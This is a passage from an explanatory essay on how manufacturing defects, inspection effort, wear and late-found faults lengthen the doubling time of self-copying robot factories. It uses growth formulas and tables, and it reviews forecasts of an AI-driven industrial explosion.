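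Long tests take up space and equipment, but they don't have to reduce a factory's output. If each robot at the Foshan factory needed five hours of testing, the factory would be testing ten robots at any given moment.

Calibration is a particular problem for humanoid robots. Li Deping of Jinan University told People's Daily Online that the industry has no common standards for components, so each robot model needs its own calibration of movement and force control. Li said this makes it extremely difficult to mass-produce robots that perform alike. Newsgd's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* also lists inconsistent quality and unstable production among the industry's widespread problems. In the Foshan factory, workers calibrate sensors while other assembly work continues, so calibration takes labour and equipment but need not delay the line. The factory's technical director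 said the challenge is to produce consistently rather than in greater volume or faster.

### Which checks have become cheaper

Automation has helped most with checks of size, shape and appearance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that 3D scanners reduce the time needed to measure parts, and that some factories have cameras inspecting products at several points on the line. It expects this to reduce demand for some inspectors, but forecasts that the total number of inspectors will still grow by 3% between 2025 and 2035. One reason it gives is that people will still have to check qualities such as taste, texture and performance.

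Robots are already taking over some performance tests. TMTPost's *全球首次人形机器人实现工段全覆盖*, citing Chinese state television, reports that eight humanoid robots run the entire testing section of a tablet computer factory in Jiangxi province, where they test functions including sound and multimedia. The operator says they take about 22 seconds per cycle, succeed 99.9% of the time and handle around 3,000 tablets a day. If the success rate applies to whole tablets, about three a day would still need someone to step in. The report doesn't give the rates of false accepts and false rejects, so the accuracy of the test results is unknown.

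Robots can also use sensors to prevent faults. China Daily reports that the Foshan factory automates 92% of its key processes, using cameras to guide parts into place and force sensors to control how hard the machines push. It says assembly errors for the most precise transmission parts stay within 0.02 mm (20 micrometres). That is accurate for assembly, but twice the 10-micrometre tolerance in the drift model.

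Software has made it cheaper to keep records of every part. The Beijing line gives each of a robot's 1,000 or more parts its own identity code, and Figure's *BotQ* describes software that stores every component's test data and tracks where it came from. Suppose a worn tool makes 40 bad gears before anyone notices, and the factory has shipped 10,000 robots. With good records, it can recall 40 robots instead of 10,000. Figure also plans to have its robots assemble key components on its production line. Its records would then need to show which robot built which, because a faulty robot could affect every robot it had helped to build.

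## How errors and checking lengthen the doubling time

A car factory that scraps a tenth of its output has a tenth fewer cars to sell. A self-copying factory that does the same also has fewer machines to build the next batch, so the loss compounds.

Suppose that machines would add new capacity at a rate k if every copy worked and nobody checked anything. In practice only a share y of the copies passes inspection, checking adds a fraction c to the work of building each copy, and machines wear out at a rate w. Capacity then grows at

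growth rate = ky/(1 + c) − w,

and the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate.

If capacity would double every year without losses, k is 0.693 per year. With a yield of 0.9 and checks that add 0.1 to the work, the doubling time rises to 1.22 years. After ten years, one machine becomes about 290 instead of 1,024. If 10% of machines also wear out each year, the doubling time is 1.17 years with perfect, unchecked copying and 1.48 years with these rejects and checks. The rejects and checks then add 27% to the doubling time instead of 22%, because the industry has to replace worn machines before it can grow.

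The table keeps the cost of checking at 10% and shows the doubling time in years.

| Yield | No wear | 10% wear a year | 20% wear a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.74 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.48 | 1.89 |
| 80% | 1.38 | 1.72 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 7.8 | shrinks |
| 20% | 5.5 | 27 | shrinks |

Growth stops when ky/(1 + c) equals w. With 10% wear a year, that happens at a yield of just under 16%. A machine then builds, on average, exactly one good successor before it wears out, which is the extinction threshold described earlier for viruses. If a single wrong part spoils a machine and the factory tests only finished machines, y is e^(−uL), and the largest machine that can keep its numbers up has

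L = ln(k/(w(1 + c)))/u

parts. With one part in 1,000 wrong, that is about 1,840 parts. Freitas and Merkle expect a limit of this kind for a proposed molecular assembler. They suggest that the error rate may be the most important obstacle to making it larger, since at some size it could no longer count on finishing a whole copying cycle without an error. Testing modules separately, as ordinary factories do, raises the limit a great deal.

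### The amount of checking that gives the fastest growth

More checking raises both y and c, so growth is fastest when y/(1 + c) is highest. Wear does not change how much checking is best. A further check is worth adding if it raises the yield by a larger percentage than it raises the total work.

Suppose 40% of a factory's copies would fail without checks, and each extra 5% of work spent on checking halves the failures.

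| Work added by checking | Yield | Doubling time without wear |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1.67 years |
| 5% | 80% | 1.31 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.22 |
| 15% | 95% | 1.21 |
| 20% | 97.5% | 1.23 |
| 30% | 99.4% | 1.31 |
| 50% | 99.96% | 1.50 |

The minimum is at about 14%, where 6% of copies still fail. A factory built purely for speed would therefore still scrap some of its output. Cells face a similar trade-off. *RNA function and phosphorus use by photosynthetic organisms* points out that a cell with fast but inaccurate ribosomes needs extra ribosomes to make replacement proteins, some of which will also be faulty. These extra ribosomes can cancel some or all of the saving from faster ones, just as a factory that scraps a tenth of its machines has to build 1.11 for each good one.

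Kowald's curve for space probes has this shape. He acknowledged that designers might avoid the curve's minimum, because probes built at that point might produce offspring that cannot replicate. In a factory, as in his probes, c should include the work of copying the checking equipment.

The importance of his argument for choosing speed over lasting accuracy depends on how steeply the curve rises beyond the minimum. In the example, raising the checking from 14% to 30% cuts failures about tenfold and lengthens the doubling time by only 8%. If real factories resemble this invented example, designers could gain a large margin of safety with a small loss of speed.

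### Faulty machines that pass inspection

So far we have assumed that every faulty machine is scrapped. We now assume that some pass inspection and build more machines with the same fault. Q is the share of a sound machine's copies that are also sound, and d is the share of faulty copies that inspectors catch.

A sound machine adds sound machines at a rate kQ. A faulty one that works at normal speed adds faulty machines at a rate k(1 − d), because inspectors stop the rest. The superiority s of sound machines is therefore 1/(1 − d). Checking and wear affect both kinds equally and drop out. Sound machines keep a lasting share of the population only if sQ exceeds 1, which is Eigen's condition, and here it becomes

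d > 1 − Q.

So the fraction of faulty copies that inspectors catch must exceed the fraction of copies that sound machines get wrong. If sound machines get one copy in ten wrong, inspectors must catch more than one in ten of the faulty copies.

| Faulty copies caught | s | sQ when Q = 0.9 | Sound machines in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 90 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 99% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 89% |
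| 20% | 1.25 | 1.13 | 56% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1 | none |
| 0% | 1 | 0.9 | none |

In living things, a faulty copier usually multiplies more slowly, and selection removes it. A grinder with a slightly curved slide may work as fast as one with a straight slide, so inspection has to catch the fault instead. Some faults do slow a machine down, which limits their spread, and a fault that stops it from building cannot spread at all. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* criticises the standard model of the error threshold for leaving out such lethal faults.

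The number of machines still doubles every year without inspection, but every 1.11 years with perfect inspection, even if the checks take no work. Anyone who counted only machines would conclude that the factory without inspectors was doing better, although its share of sound machines was falling towards zero. Bull and colleagues similarly distinguish between a virus population losing its best type and the whole population dying out.

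An average catch rate can also hide a dangerous fault. Inspectors might catch 95% of all faulty copies but have no test for one rare fault. For that fault d is zero, so it spreads however rare it is, though perhaps slowly. If 1% of sound machines' copies acquire an undetectable fault, 13% of machines have it after 20 doublings, when the industry has grown a million-fold. If 10% of copies acquire it, three-quarters of machines have it by then. Whether sQ exceeds 1 determines the eventual outcome, which an industry that stops growing after 20 doublings may never reach.

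Project Dyson is a volunteer group that plans self-copying foundries in space. Its *Autonomous replication failure modes across generations* (2026) proposes a form of selection by rule, in which a machine may not copy itself if it performs below a set minimum. The group also worries that the number of machines could outgrow the capacity to inspect them. Inspection could keep up if each new factory built its share of the equipment, but a faulty machine might then build the gauge meant to detect its own fault.

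### Faults found late

Some faults appear only after months of use. Suppose a fault enters production and nobody notices for a time D. If the population doubles every T and few machines wear out, the share of all machines built since the fault began is

1 − 2^(−D/T).

| Time to notice the fault | Doubling in a year | Doubling in a month | Doubling in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.3% | 15% | 50% |
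| 1 month | 5.6% | 50% | 95% |
| 3 months | 16% | 87.5% | 99.99% |
| 1 year | 50% | 99.98% | almost all |

To keep the affected share below 10%, someone has to notice the error within about 15% of the doubling time. That is 55 days if the industry doubles in a year, under five days if it doubles in a month, and about a day if it doubles in a week.

If the owners take three months to find a fault and then scrap everything built since it began, they lose three months of growth, however fast the industry grows. How much this lengthens the doubling time depends on how often it happens. Suppose a new fault appears after every four doublings and takes three months to find. An industry that doubles in a year then needs four years and three months for four doublings, which is 6% longer than it would need without the fault. One that doubles in a month needs seven months instead of four, which is 75%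 longer. Repairing the machines would usually take much less work than replacing them, but a fault that also affects what they build may leave thousands of suspect parts to trace.

Burn-in before each new machine starts to build would catch some of these faults, but it delays growth even if it takes no work. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, one of a series of online essays on how fast an automated economy could grow, gives an equation for construction delays that applies here too. With a delay L, the machines now at work are those that existed a time L ago, when there were fewer of them. The growth rate r, ignoring wear, therefore satisfies

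r = k e^(−rL).

Testing new machines for a month lengthens a one-year doubling time by about 6%, a one-month doubling time to 1.56 months, and a one-week doubling time to almost three weeks. In the one-week case, doubling the machines' building speed would only reduce the doubling time to about two weeks, because most of that time would be spent waiting for tests. A factory could avoid much of the delay by giving new machines work that is easy to check, such as making brackets and covers, until they have proved reliable.

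After detecting a fault, the factory still has to find its cause. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) examines how evidence of a malfunctioning stage fades as a product goes through later stages, where rework and other defects can mask it. In its chipmaking example, a final test costs $10 a wafer and an inspection partway through costs $50. Relying on the final test alone would take more wafers than the budget allows, but a single inspection after stage 25 solves the problem. The best place for the inspection changes when some stages obscure the evidence more than others, and in a second example it is after stage 16. A self-copying industry has a longer chain to search, since the cause may lie in a machine that built the machine that made the part.

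### How Forethought estimates the doubling time

Errors and checking should change forecasts of robots building robots significantly only if the forecasts don't already allow for them. *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 research note, uses two methods and puts the first doublings at about a year.

One estimate of the doubling time compares what factories produce with the buildings and equipment they use. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so they would take about two years to produce as much as they already had. If new equipment went to work at once, compounding would shorten this to 1.4 years, though wear would lengthen it again. *The industrial explosion* then assumes that capable AI managers would make factories two to four times as productive, which brings the estimate to a year or less. Its other figures would justify a factor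 of six, but it rejects that as too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A simple calculation gives about five months. Allowing for complications such as the need to build factories from scratch lengthens that to between one and two years, and cheaper design and management shorten it to about one year. Forethought gives this method less weight. The estimate is also rough, since the same appendix later refers to "a few years".

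Neither method has a separate term for defects, but both already account for them. A gear maker that scraps one gear in 20 buys steel for 20 gears and sells 19. Its machines spend time on the scrapped gear, and its gauges are part of its equipment, so the ratio of output to capital includes these losses. Similarly, the price of a robot has to cover the maker's tests and rejects, unless the maker sells at a loss.

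Such an estimate already includes today's losses, so multiplying it by 1.22 would count them twice. The correction should cover only the difference between a self-copying factory's losses and today's. Suppose present factories have a yield of 95% and checks that add 5% to the work. If self-copying factories had the 90% yield and 10% checking work used above, a forecast of one year should become 1.11 years.

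Forethought bases its eventual doubling times of days or weeks partly on animals. Fruit flies take a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. By the note's arithmetic, two flies could become 202 in eight days, doubling about every 1.2 days. This assumes that every egg becomes an adult. If only one in ten did, the two flies would become 22, and the doubling time would still be only 2.3 days. A fly can lose most of its young and still multiply quickly because it has so many, and an egg that fails early has used little food. A factory that builds one copy of itself at a time has no other copies under way to make up for a failed one.

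The note also extrapolates from how costs fall as production grows. It finds that after a billion-fold increase in the number of robots, the doubling time could fall to a few days on cautious assumptions, or a few hours on moderate ones. Costs usually fall partly because less is scrapped, so this method allows for some improvement in quality. But a fault that takes three months to appear may still take three months, even if the doubling time falls to a few hours.

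### Forecasts from the whole supply chain

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses American government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* explains the calculation, which covers 398 industries. It solves for the fastest rate at which they can all grow together if they reinvest everything, after subtracting wear, typically 10% to 20% a year for equipment and 2% to 4% for structures. With allowances for construction delays and scarcer minerals, the doubling time ranges from nine months, if every plant ran around the clock, to 1.2 years.

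An economy with a single industry shows how defects enter such a calculation. Let b be the capital needed for each unit of yearly output and a the share of output that the industry uses up as materials. If a share y of the output is good,

growth rate = (y − a)/b − w.

With b = 1, a = 0.4 and w = 0.08, a perfect yield gives a doubling time of 1.33 years, and a 90% yield gives 1.65 years, which is 24% longer. The first growth model would give an increase of 13% for the same wear. Rejects lengthen the doubling time more in this model because scrapping a machine also wastes the steel and motors in it, and making those produced rejects too. Recycling the scrap would recover part of the loss.

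The government tables are based on real factories, so they already include current defects all along the chain. But they describe an economy in which most factories are old. A fast-growing industry consists largely of new factories, which usually have low yields until their staff have adjusted the equipment and solved the early problems. If the industry doubles every year, half of its capacity is less than a year old.

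If a new factory produces only half its normal output for its first six months, a doubling time of one year becomes 1.15 years, and a doubling time of one month becomes 1.8 months. This slow start is probably the most important way present averages could mislead, and its effect is proportionally larger when doubling is faster, unless new factories also learn faster. Copying a proven design exactly should help, since the second factory can start with the solutions found at the first.

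*The AI industrial explosion part 3* partly allows for this. It adds a delay for getting new plants to work properly in industries such as metals, chemicals and chipmaking. It assumes that AI could cut these delays to about a third, but counts the slow rise of yields in new chip factories among the limits that AI cannot remove. Even so, it arrives at a doubling time of four to eight months, partly by assuming that average plants would partly catch up with the best. The best tenth of plants get at least 50% more output than the average from the same inputs, presumably in part because they have less scrap and rework.

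The essay also assumes that machines would be cheaper and wear out sooner, which allows faster growth. When an economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment, because nearly all of its output comes when that output is a negligible part of the total. The essay counts the extra replacements, but cheap machines might also lose their accuracy sooner and need more frequent calibration, which would raise c.

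Averages across an economy can also hide a shortage of the most accurate parts. Epoch AI found that the part most likely to limit humanoid robot production is the precision reducer, a gearbox made to micrometre tolerances that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Rejected reducers would slow growth much more than rejected covers, even if the average yield stayed the same.

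### Critics who raise quality directly

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman proposed an automated machine shop one metre across that would copy itself in five weeks. He started from the assumption that a machinist would need a year to build a full-sized shop. He divided that by five because the tools are a fifth of the normal size and by four because the machine never rests, then doubled the result because robots are clumsy.

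A reader asked how much precision each generation would lose. Feynman replied that toolmakers learned between 1750 and 1840 to make precise tools with less precise ones, and that applying their methods a little in every generation would keep precision constant. This agrees with the history of scraped plates and selected screws. His five-week estimate includes no separate time for this work, although he based the machinist's year on the prices of machine tools, which include the cost of their makers' checks and rejects.

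The small scale could be a bigger problem. A tool a fifth of the size needs tolerances about five times as tight. In the earlier example, tightening the tolerance from 10 micrometres to 2 cuts the share of good parts from nearly 99% to 38%. The small machines would have to be more accurate in absolute terms to keep the same yield.

Another reader described a company that had tried for more than ten years to fully automate its machining. Its robot cells had measuring machines to check the finished parts, and they often ran for over six hours without help, though some needed frequent attention. If Feynman's machine needed help every six hours, it would need help 140 times while building one copy. He accepts that the help available to each machine would have to fall exponentially as the machines multiplied.

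Project Dyson raises the question of what would happen if quality fell by 1% in each generation while 1,000 foundries grew to a million. That growth takes ten doublings. If building slowed by 1% with each doubling, the ten doublings would take about 5% longer than planned. If it slowed by 5% each time, they would take 27% longer. A steady loss of speed is therefore tolerable over ten doublings. The same decline would be more serious if it pushed a critical dimension out of tolerance and stopped the machines from building.

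Other sceptics doubt that factories can do without people. Quality Magazine, a trade publication for quality control, accepts that cameras can find defects at high speed but says factories without workers would be limited and specialised. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about whether AI systems could ever sustain themselves. One issue is tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but do not write down, and knowing when a part looks wrong is often tacit.

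Binder answers objections about raw materials, regulation and slow adoption. He does not discuss defects, but his reply to people who think some jobs will resist automation can be applied to inspection. If humans still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. Inspectors make up about 3% of American manufacturing workers. If inspection were the only job left for people, and the rest of the manufacturing workforce could learn it, output could grow about 33-fold, or five doublings, before inspectors ran short. That would take five years at a doubling time of one year and five months at a doubling time of one month.
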